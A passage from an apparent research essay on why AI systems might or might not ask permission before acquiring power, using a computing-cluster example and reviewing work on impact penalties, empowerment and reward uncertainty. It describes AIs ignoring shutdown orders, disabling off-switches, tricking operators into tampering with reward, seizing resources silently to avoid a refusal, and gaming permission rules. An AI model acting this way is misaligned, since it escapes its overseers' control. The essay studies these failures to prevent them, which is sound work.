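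By Theorem 5, the maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way if it is wrong about β. An error in β only multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the same action best. Such an error can change what the robot in Theorem 1 does, because β determines how much orders count relative to its earlier beliefs. Deciding that a principal was irrational would therefore not lead a maximum-likelihood robot to start ignoring her. But the robot would still take the cluster if all its hypotheses favoured doing so, since it too must choose one of them.

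The robot's readiness to obey a first order can, however, be used to test whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. With the right features, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, people's orders don't fit its model, and it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with all the features did just as well.

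Carey objects that the test can miss errors elsewhere in the model. Suppose a robot confuses two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. Each time, it sees the human ordering "the action" and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. After the initial period, it performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore every order to shut down and still pass the test.

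The test could also miss an objection to the AI's power, because its result depends on which orders people give early. If the first ten orders all concern which results to produce, a model that covers only results can explain them. The AI would then pass the test and no longer simply obey, and this might happen before its principals first mention the cluster.

A robot can also keep checking its hypotheses as it works. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates how well its hypotheses explain each thing a person does. In one example, a robot arm is carrying a mug and knows only about its distance from the table. A person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright. An ordinary learner assumes that she is trying to change the distance, learns a false preference, and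 starts to move erratically. The new method compares her push with the easiest push that would have changed the distance by the same amount. If hers took much more effort, the robot concludes that she was probably trying to do something else.

This is the same evidence that made the AI in the table think its principal's orders were random. Repeated orders that fit none of the AI's hypotheses may mean that she is unreliable, or that the hypotheses are incomplete. Bobu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask her what she means, while a robot carrying out its own task near a person could discard the correction and carry on. Carrying on is fairly harmless when the robot is moving a mug, but an AI that is about to take a cluster would then take it despite her objection.

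They also point out a problem with simply giving robots richer models. A person may want something that none of the robot's hypotheses cover, yet her actions may still fit one of them fairly well. The robot then mistakes the gap in its model for slight noise, and more flexible hypotheses make this mistake more likely. It would need many more corrections, of different kinds, to find out that no single hypothesis fits them all.

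Once a robot knows that it is missing a feature, people can teach it that feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an existing method in which a person moves a robot from situations where the feature is strong to situations where it is weak. For example, she might start with the arm above a laptop and move it away. A neural network learns the feature from a few such movements. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) goes further and decides for itself what to ask about. It looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, tells her which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations. The robot learned better this way, both in simulation and with real users, but it can ask only about features already on its list.

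An assistant based on a language model can add to its list of hypotheses. The one that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built revises its interpretations of a request as the conversation continues. If a principal said "those machines belong to other people", such an assistant could add a hypothesis that it had not considered before. The lemma would still apply to whatever list the assistant had at that moment, but one objection could change the list.

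A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* mentions other remedies from statistics: including many different models, using nonparametric models (which can grow more complex as data arrive), and using "safe Bayes", a cautious form of updating for cases where every model may be wrong.

### When people want a robot to disobey

Milli and colleagues reject the simplest remedy, making robots always obey, as a long-term aim. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they think a self-driving car should not obey a child, but they also think it should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow. For now, they think robots should err on the side of obedience, because the robots' models of people will almost certainly be wrong.

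Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a guide dog, which refuses to walk forward if a car is coming. In Mirsky's account, a robot that disobeys well first needs to understand its standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe. It then works out what the handler wants and how she plans to get it, and checks whether the plan conflicts with those goals. If it does, the robot can suggest another plan or ask what she means, and it overrides her only if necessary. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, agree that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but add that machines are sometimes wrong too, and that people should not always accept their refusals.

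These are good arguments against blind obedience, but most of the examples concern a machine that refuses to do something dangerous, not an AI that does something people have forbidden, such as taking a cluster. Designers could allow such refusals and rule out nearly all forbidden actions. The child in the car shows why they might still want exceptions, since obeying the child would give control to a less competent driver.

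Mirsky's procedure also depends on the robot's standing goals. If none of them covers who controls the machines, the AI will find no conflict between those goals and its plan, and will see the principal's objection as an obstacle to a good result. Asking her to confirm the order might not help either. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sometimes asks for confirmation, which is a sensible way to catch mistaken commands. But if all the AI's hypotheses favour taking the cluster, a second "no" can't change its decision, and may only make it trust her less.

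*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) tests disobedience more systematically, in a simulation where a robot receives orders that may be risky, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can obey, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. Removing the option to obey when the risk was high eliminated unsafe obedience, while training methods designed for safety also tended to make robots overcautious. A good score shows that a robot can refuse a dangerous order, but not that it would stop when told to.

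### Corrections at larger scale

A robot can also ignore a correction when the person's true goal is among its hypotheses and she makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns placing the last two blocks of a structure. The goal is either to put both blocks at the side or to put one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants both at the side, but the robot gives this goal a probability of 0.3. She places her block at the side.

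A robot that takes this literally reasons that someone with the other goal would have done the same half the time. It raises the probability of her true goal to about 0.46, which is still less than half, so it puts its own block on top. If she had placed her block on top, she would only have reinforced the robot's mistake, so nothing she could do would get her the right structure. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong goal.

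Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted a block on top, she could have put it there herself, so a block at the side must mean that she wants both at the side. In the limit where both players choose without error, she can then correct the robot whatever it believed at first. But her move can only signal a goal that the robot already considers possible.

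The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* has far more goals to consider, since a player might have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures in mind. It learns well from corrections, so if it builds a wall too high and the player breaks one or two of the extra blocks, it removes the rest. People who built with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

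Each of those goals is an arrangement of blocks, and the shared reward depends only on how close the structure is to that arrangement, no matter who places the blocks. If a player wanted to build the roof herself, none of the 10⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses would include that preference. If she broke a correctly placed block to show that she wanted to do the building, the assistant could interpret this only as a mistake or as evidence that she wanted a different house.

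The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, to give it a clearer signal to learn from. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

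## Value hypotheses that treat an AI's power, or people's loss of it, as a cost

Designers could fill gaps like the Minecraft assistant's by giving an AI hypotheses under which its own power, or people's loss of power, makes an outcome worse. Researchers have formalised several such values, mostly as goals for an AI to hold with certainty. But such an AI would have no more reason to ask about the computing cluster than one that was certain of the opposite. It would have a reason to ask only if it were unsure or if people's permission mattered to its goal.

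### Penalising changes in what an AI can do

Turner calls the penalty in his grid-world experiments attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent has a main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones, which can be random. The attainable utility of an auxiliary function is how much reward the agent could collect if it started pursuing that function. The agent loses reward whenever an action changes its attainable utilities, compared with doing nothing:

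R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the main reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary function i after action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the cluster is available only now and would raise the AI's chance of producing any one of three results from 0.6 to 0.8. If each auxiliary function rewards one of these results, the fraction in the formula is 0.6/1.8, or one third. An AI whose main goal is a quick answer gains 0.2 by taking the cluster and loses λ/3, so it leaves the cluster alone if λ is above 0.6, as it is at Turner's default of 0.67.

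Turner reasons that designers will sometimes specify the wrong goal and need to correct it. An agent that stays equally able to pursue many random goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue nearly every goal, and people could then no longer correct it.

Turner tested the idea in five small grid worlds. In four of them, an agent could reach its goal but might, depending on the world, push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and might then put the vase back on the belt.

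| Version of the agent | What it did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Cornered the crate, bumped into the person, disabled the off-switch |
| Compares attainable utilities with those at the start | Disabled the off-switch, stopped the pallet |
| Compares them with a world in which it had never acted | Put the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Penalises only losses of ability | Disabled the off-switch |
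| Compares each action with doing nothing, looking one step ahead | Disabled the off-switch |
| Makes the same comparison, looking nine steps ahead | Nothing |

The agent that put the vase back was offsetting. It collected its reward, then lowered its penalty by restoring the world to what it would have been without the agent. In the crate world, five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce careful behaviour.

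Turner then moved to SafeLife, a set of much larger game levels with billions of states, where an agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells and can easily wreck fragile green patterns nearby. A single auxiliary function was enough here. It summarised the screen as one number, and a neural network had learned it from random exploration. On one task, the penalised agent did 39 per cent as much damage as an ordinary agent and earned 11 per cent more reward. On another, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the damage. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

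These results are good for a method whose definition doesn't refer to crates or green cells. But they are about side effects, and only the off-switch test is about power.

The off-switch test also reveals a weakness. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing at the first, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately hardly changes what the agent can attain. With one auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and a discount rate of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when it should be 250. Looking nine steps ahead solves this, because by then an agent that has done nothing will have been switched off.

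But this solution depends on the opportunity lapsing. If the AI could take the cluster at any time, it could still do so after nine idle steps. Its attainable utilities therefore already include the cluster, and taking it now only saves a step. The fraction in the formula falls from one third to about 0.004, so the AI loses about 0.003 and gains 0.2. AUP can restrain an AI from seizing a passing chance at power, but it does little to stop the AI from taking power that has always been within its reach.

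The AUP penalty doesn't make the AI ask either, because it treats power that people grant the same as power that the AI takes. Suppose the AI can get the cluster only by requesting it now, and its principals would agree half the time. The request raises each attainable utility from 0.6 to 0.7 on average. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.11 and the gain is 0.1, so the AI doesn't make the request.

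Uncertainty about the penalty can restore a reason to ask. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that its principals want its power limited, with λ at 1.2, and 0.7 to the hypothesis that they don't mind. If the cluster is again available only now, taking it produces a net loss of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and a net gain of 0.2 under the second. An AI that couldn't ask would take it, but finding out which hypothesis is right is worth 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because the AI could then avoid the loss if the first is right.

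### An agent with no use for outside power

A designer could instead try to make power useless to the agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The agent is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. By the time the agent's actions could affect the outside world, it has already received all of that episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious".

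This agent does consult someone. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions, so that it can learn from them. The probability of this is

min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain is how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. This rule differs from the value of information, because it counts any change in belief, including one that would leave every decision the same. The agent may therefore consult its mentor when an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would see no point in asking.

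The agent will not consult its mentor forever, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of its consultation probabilities have a finite expected sum over all episodes, which means that the probability falls to zero. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Throughout, the mentor shows the agent how to act but doesn't grant it permission.

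The agent must also *believe* that outside power is useless, which is harder to guarantee. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later alter the memory. The agent's past experience can't rule out this belief if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

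Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that an accurate model which includes irrelevant events outside the room needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model which leaves them out. Given this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as this preference grows stronger. As preliminary evidence for the assumption, they survey ten simulated control tasks, in which successful programs tended to use larger neural networks for larger environments. No real computer could come close to running the agent, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

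This design removes the incentive more thoroughly than AUP does, but only for an AI that does nothing except talk to one person in a room. An AI that runs a laboratory's research project has to schedule jobs and use shared machines. To make it unambitious in this sense, its principals would have to take away the work that led it to consider the cluster.

### Making people's power the goal

Other proposals measure what people can do instead of what the AI can do. Most start from *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment in a state s is

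max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of her actions, p(A) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and S_T is the state of the world T steps later. I is mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the state that results. If she can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If nothing she does makes any difference, it is zero.

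*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's reward. The assistant then doesn't need a theory of what the person wants. In the paper's illustration, a robot controls four doors and opens two. It leaves the third shut because the person can't fit through it, and the fourth because it leads to the same place as one of the open doors.

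In a simulated grid world where heavy blocks surrounded a person, an assistant that tried to infer her goal from a long list freed her to reach it only half the time, and sometimes put a block on the goal itself. An assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time, although she took more steps to get there. When the list contained only two goals, one of them correct, inferring her goal also worked every time and was quicker.

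Du and colleagues also trained an assistant to help 20 people land a simulated spacecraft. To save computation, they used the spread of positions the craft could reach as a rough substitute for empowerment. Adding this to the assistant's reward raised successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. But when they gave this term too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft can reach more positions from the air than from the ground. An AI with this goal could likewise stop people from making any choice that would leave them with fewer options.

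It also matters whose options the AI counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a bystander into the grid alongside the user. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and measured the bystander's empowerment with a trained assistant and with one that moved at random. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

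| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when it maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant gained nothing from the bystander's losses themselves. In one layout, the bystander began boxed into a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left the boxes there. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when calculating the user's options, so it had less reason to interfere.

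The cluster case is similar. An AI that learns only what its own principals want may see the other teams as interference, and its principals may never object, because they lose nothing.

One remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that pursued the sum of the two. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. A simple sum would still let an assistant take a lot of empowerment from one person if it gave slightly more to another.

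### Protecting people who have little power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a measure that limits such trades. They start from goals that a person might have, without asking which she does have. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates C_g, roughly the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, given her own mistakes and how the AI would behave. Her power in bits is

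I = log₂ Σ C_g²

summed over all the goals. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives a formula for combining the power of several people. In its simplest form, the formula is

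P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

summed over people. Each person's term shrinks towards zero as her power grows, so further gains to the powerful count for very little.

Suppose two teams can each bring about any of four results. Each team then has 2 bits, and the sum inside the logarithm is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the AI takes the cluster and leaves one team with only two possible results, that team's term alone is 1/2, so the sum will be higher than before and P will be lower, however much the other team gains. With three teams, the other two could make up for the loss, but if they gained equally, each would need to end up with more than eight possible results. An AI that gave this measure some probability of being right would therefore have a hypothesis that counted against taking the cluster whenever doing so hurt another team badly.

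In a simulation by Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximised a human's power by such a measure fetched a key, unlocked a door that blocked her way, and moved aside to let her through. It did this in all five training runs, without knowing that her goal was behind the door. It took the key without asking, because having the key helped it increase her power. She was the only person in the simulation, so nobody else could have wanted the door locked.

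An AI with this goal sometimes asks people to confirm their orders, in case they made a mistake. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a human errs 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her measured ability to get what she wants is 0.891. One confirmation raises it to 0.964 and a second lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks once. It would have no reason to ask if she never made mistakes. It is also checking an order she has already given, rather than seeking permission for a plan of its own.

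The same paper finds that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would disable the pause button too if it thought people were too likely to press either button, or if its help was too important to them. The paper also warns that the robot might gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

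A more basic difficulty is that the measure includes what people can get *with the AI's help*. Suppose a team can produce any of four results on its own machines. If the AI took those machines and then produced whichever of eight results the team ordered, the team's measured power would rise from 2 bits to 3. The human-power hypothesis would then favour the acquisition, as all the other hypotheses do, and the AI would again have no reason to ask first.

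Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random, or even against people's power. This would discourage dependence on the AI, but perhaps not enough. If the team would get nothing after such a change, the AI would have to consider the change about 29 per cent likely before the team's present power fell back to 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure would lower this figure because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An AI confident that it would stay helpful would still take the machines.

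### Valuing the question itself

People often want to be asked even when everyone knows what they will say. If a colleague borrows your car without asking, you may mind even if they were right that you would have agreed. If the AI's principals feel this way, asking them has value apart from anything the AI might learn.

Experimental evidence suggests that people value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz found the terms on which each subject was indifferent between making a decision and letting a partner make it. They then offered the same subjects lotteries with the same chances and payoffs as those two options, but with no decision to make. The large majority valued the lottery that matched delegating more than the one that matched deciding, so they had been giving up some expected benefit to keep the decision. The subjects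 were dividing modest sums in a laboratory, so we can't infer from the result how much people would mind an AI taking shared machines.

Here is one way to write such a value down, again with illustrative numbers.

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| The AI asks, hears "yes" and takes the cluster | 8 |
| The AI takes the cluster without asking | 6 |
| The AI carries on without the cluster | 5 |
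| The AI asks, hears "no" and takes the cluster anyway | −20 |

If the AI is certain that its principals would agree, it learns nothing from their answer. But asking is still worth 2 points under this hypothesis, because taking the cluster is worth 8 if the AI asks first and 6 if it doesn't. If the AI gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.3, and taking the cluster is worth 8 under all its other hypotheses whether or not it asks, then asking is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points.

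This undermines the argument's first step, that a question has value only if some answer could change what the agent does. That is true when asking only supplies information. But when people care how the AI got its machines, asking before taking them leads to a different outcome from taking them without asking. This is an example of Sen's point that preferences can depend on who does the choosing.

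But these values can also give the AI a reason not to ask. Suppose this hypothesis is certain, the AI expects a "yes" with probability q, and it would obey a "no". Asking is then worth 8q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 3q. If q is below one third, this is less than the 6 from taking the cluster without asking. An AI that expects a refusal therefore takes the cluster without asking, because its principals would mind that less than open defiance. This means it doesn't ask in the cases where asking matters most.

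Designers can avoid this by ensuring that the AI values taking the cluster without asking no more than leaving it alone. If taking it without asking is worth 4 instead of 6, the AI asks whenever there is any chance of a "yes" and otherwise keeps using its own machines. So an AI must value asking and also regard power taken without permission as worse than no extra power.

Valuing only the act of asking would not help much either. If the table gave 8 points for taking the cluster after any answer, the AI could ask, hear "no" and take it anyway. The large loss in the last row gives the AI a reason to accept a "no", so the principals decide whether it takes the cluster.

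### Written rules about power

Developers can also write such a requirement down as a rule and train a model to follow it. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. Anthropic intends this commitment to hold independently of the model's other values and of how unsure the model is about its own judgement. This approach deliberately avoids relying on uncertainty to produce deference, since a commitment of this kind would hold even if all the model's value hypotheses favoured taking power.

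A rule like this removes unauthorised acquisition from the AI's options. Suppose taking the cluster gains 6, 3 or 1 points under three equally likely hypotheses, for an average of 3.33. Without the rule, asking permission is worth nothing. With it, the AI can take the cluster only if someone approves. If it expects approval with probability 0.8, asking is worth 0.8 × 3.33 = 2.67. The AI asks because it needs permission, even though learning which hypothesis is true would not change its preference.

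The AI then also has a reason to get permission by whatever means the rule allows. It could ask the most lenient of its principals, describe the plan vaguely, or rely on an old approval for something similar. It could also gather many small permissions that nobody would have granted together. People who work under rules commonly do these things too, and a rule against unauthorised power needs some account of what counts as valid authorisation.

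A rule's wording also affects which acquisitions it covers. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, told the assistant not to pursue computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves. An AI that took the cluster to finish its principals' project would be treating computing power as a means, so that clause alone would not forbid this. The same version also told the assistant to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which comes closer to requiring permission.

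Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, so a rule that covers only ends leaves out most of the cases that worry people. A rule that covers means has to let the AI use ordinary ones without asking, because an AI that asked before opening every file would be useless. Somebody must decide when a research assistant's use of machines stops being normal and becomes an acquisition of power. If the AI makes that decision and sees no objection to taking the cluster, it may classify doing so as normal use and never ask permission.

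## How much weight a dissenting hypothesis needs

A dissenting hypothesis gives an AI a reason to ask before acquiring power only if the hypothesis's probability, multiplied by the loss from not asking if it is true, exceeds the loss from asking. An AI given such a hypothesis could still never ask, because the probability and the first loss both depend on choices that designers can easily overlook.

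### The size of the loss

In the cluster example, the dissenting hypothesis has a probability of 2 per cent and taking the cluster loses 45 points under it, so asking is worth 0.9 points. The figure of 45 is partly arbitrary, because multiplying every value of a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. But if the AI rescales the utility function of only one hypothesis, its behaviour can change.

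| Loss under the dissenting hypothesis | What the AI does if it can't ask | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Takes the cluster | 0.09 |
| 45 | Takes the cluster | 0.90 |
| 237 | Is indifferent | 4.74 |
| 450 | Leaves the cluster alone | 4.74 |

If the possible loss is above 237 points, the expected loss from taking the cluster is greater than the expected gain, so the AI leaves it alone by default. Asking is then worth the 4.74 points that the AI could gain under its other two hypotheses, and a larger loss doesn't increase that value.

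An AI may not be able to learn the right scale from people's choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that if an AI sees only which of two options a person prefers, it can learn the order of her preferences but not their strength. It could learn that its principals prefer to stay in charge of the cluster without learning whether they would accept a day's delay to stay in charge.

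Designers could put the hypotheses on a common scale by using something that matters equally under each, such as a day's delay. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* how this can go wrong for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

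### Putting hypotheses on one scale

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors look for a scale that gives theories "equal say", meaning that two theories with equal probability have equal influence. Each method they compare picks a statistic, such as the range between the best and worst options, and rescales the theories so that the statistic is the same for all of them.

The table shows what six of these methods imply for the cluster, using illustrative numbers. The AI assigns a probability of 0.98 to hypotheses that concern only research results. Under these, the utilities of all the options it might face are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and taking the cluster gains 0.2. Under the remaining hypothesis, all unauthorised acquisitions are equally bad and all other options are equally acceptable. One option in a hundred is an unauthorised acquisition. The table scales the gain under the research hypotheses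 to 1.

| What the method makes equal | Loss under the dissenting hypothesis | What the AI does if it can't ask | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average option and the worst | 2.5 | Takes the cluster | 0.05 |
| Range | 5 | Takes the cluster | 0.10 |
| Variance | 14.5 | Takes the cluster | 0.29 |
| Average gap between two options | 84 | Leaves it alone | 0.98 |
| Average distance from the median option | 125 | Leaves it alone | 0.98 |
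| Gap between the best option and the average | 250 | Leaves it alone | 0.98 |

The AI's beliefs are the same in every row, yet the method decides whether it takes the cluster.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the methods in the first and last rows because they treat mirror-image theories differently. One favours theories with a few very good options, and the other those with a few very bad ones. They reject range because it ignores everything between the extremes. It can make an absolutist's ban on lying count as much as ten billion lives of agony, so a tiny probability of absolutism would stop someone from lying to a murderer to save her family.

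They tentatively favour variance for two reasons. First, a theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that indifference. Second, variance is the only one of these statistics for which a small increase in a theory's probability improves the expected result, judged by that theory's own standards, by the same amount for every theory.

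Normalising by variance gives a ban more weight when the forbidden acts are rarer. Asking would be worth only 0.06 if half of the AI's options were unauthorised acquisitions, but the AI would leave the cluster alone if only one in ten thousand were. Adding many near-identical ways of seizing machines to the list of options would therefore weaken the objection to seizing them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the probability the agent originally gave to facing them, which limits this problem but makes the scale depend on a guess.

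Calculating the scale from the current decision alone would be easier, but when there are only two options, all six methods make the gap between the options equal under every hypothesis. Asking is then worth just 0.02, however serious the loss is under the dissenting hypothesis. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that calculating the scale this way ignores real differences in stakes and can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

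The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* connects the method in the last row with the value of information. The gap between the best option and the average is how much an agent that knew nothing about its utility function would gain by discovering it, since it would otherwise choose at random. The method makes this gap the same for every hypothesis, so each is equally worth discovering for such an agent. An AI deciding about the cluster already knows a good deal, so the method doesn't make asking equally valuable to it in each case.

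One could also object to giving theories equal say. Theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake under a theory, perhaps the scale should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They think it is still a reasonable guide when there is no fact about how the theories compare, or when an unlikely theory would otherwise dominate every decision.

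### How a hypothesis loses its probability

Even a well-scaled hypothesis may have almost no probability left by the time the AI has a chance to take power. Suppose the AI initially gives the dissenting hypothesis a 2 per cent probability and often asks its principals for small amounts of extra computing time, which they approve. It assumes that people who mind losing control would approve such requests only 80 per cent as often as people who don't, so each approval multiplies the odds of the dissenting hypothesis by 0.8. The last column shows how many independent objections, each from someone who is right 95 per cent of the time, it would then take to persuade the AI to leave the cluster alone.

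| Approvals so far | Probability of the dissenting hypothesis | Worth of a perfect answer | Objections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.22% | 0.098 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.024% | 0.011 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.0025% | 0.001 | 3 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. People who want to stay in charge may be happy to approve requests, because a request leaves them in charge. If they approve as often as everyone else, the approvals are no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 2 per cent.

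Wrong assumptions of this kind seem to be the main danger. A proof in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the result that, if a hypothesis is true and correctly predicts the evidence, the chance that updating ever cuts its probability to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 per cent. A true dissenting hypothesis would therefore seldom fall from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent by bad luck alone.

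A hypothesis with a probability of zero can never recover, because Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them. Designers can cause this by leaving a hypothesis out, and the AI can cause it by formulating one too strictly. If the AI assumes that people who value control *never* let anyone take machines without asking, a single exception reduces that hypothesis's probability to zero. A program that deletes its least probable hypotheses to save memory can also cause this problem.

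### Planning for the worst case

An unlikely hypothesis may have much more influence on an AI that doesn't average its hypotheses. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, she wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but she forgets to mention lava because her training maps contain none. Rewards that penalise lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot considers them as likely as the one she wrote.

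The robot then samples reward functions from its beliefs and picks the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when no sensor reading specifically indicated lava. An AI whose designers had tested it only on its own machines could similarly infer that its reward function was a poor guide to whether it should take over other people's machines. But the AI can't sample a reward function that it has no way to represent.

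An unlikely hypothesis counts only if it appears in the sample, and once it appears, its probability makes no further difference. Larger samples are more likely to include it. A hypothesis with a probability of 2 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of ten, 64 per cent in a sample of fifty and 98 per cent in a sample of two hundred.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to all the utilities under one hypothesis can change which case is worst. If the AI scores each option against carrying on without the cluster, taking the cluster scores 6, 3 and −45 under the three hypotheses, so the AI doesn't take it. It still wouldn't if the loss were 0.001 points instead of 45. If the AI instead scores each option against taking the cluster, carrying on without it scores −6, −3 and 45. The worst of these is −6, so the AI takes the cluster.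 One of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try is the robot's starting position, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure.

With carrying on as the reference point, this AI is cautious but has no reason to ask. It judges asking by the worst answer it could get, which is "no". That answer would leave it where it started, so asking gains nothing, and any delay makes asking worse than carrying on. It would still ask which of two teams' jobs to stop if either answer would let it do better than carrying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. The AI would need some other rule for deciding when to ask them.

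*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a different form of risk aversion, which favours actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled hypotheses. This can give an AI a reason to ask even when all its hypotheses favour the same action. Suppose taking the cluster gains 6, 3 or 1 points, depending on which hypothesis is right. If the AI dislikes variation enough, it will carry on without the cluster, although every hypothesis favours taking it. Learning which hypothesis is right would remove the variation and let it go ahead. But the AI will also hesitate over many harmless actions merely because it doesn't know how good they are.

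### Pessimism with a mentor

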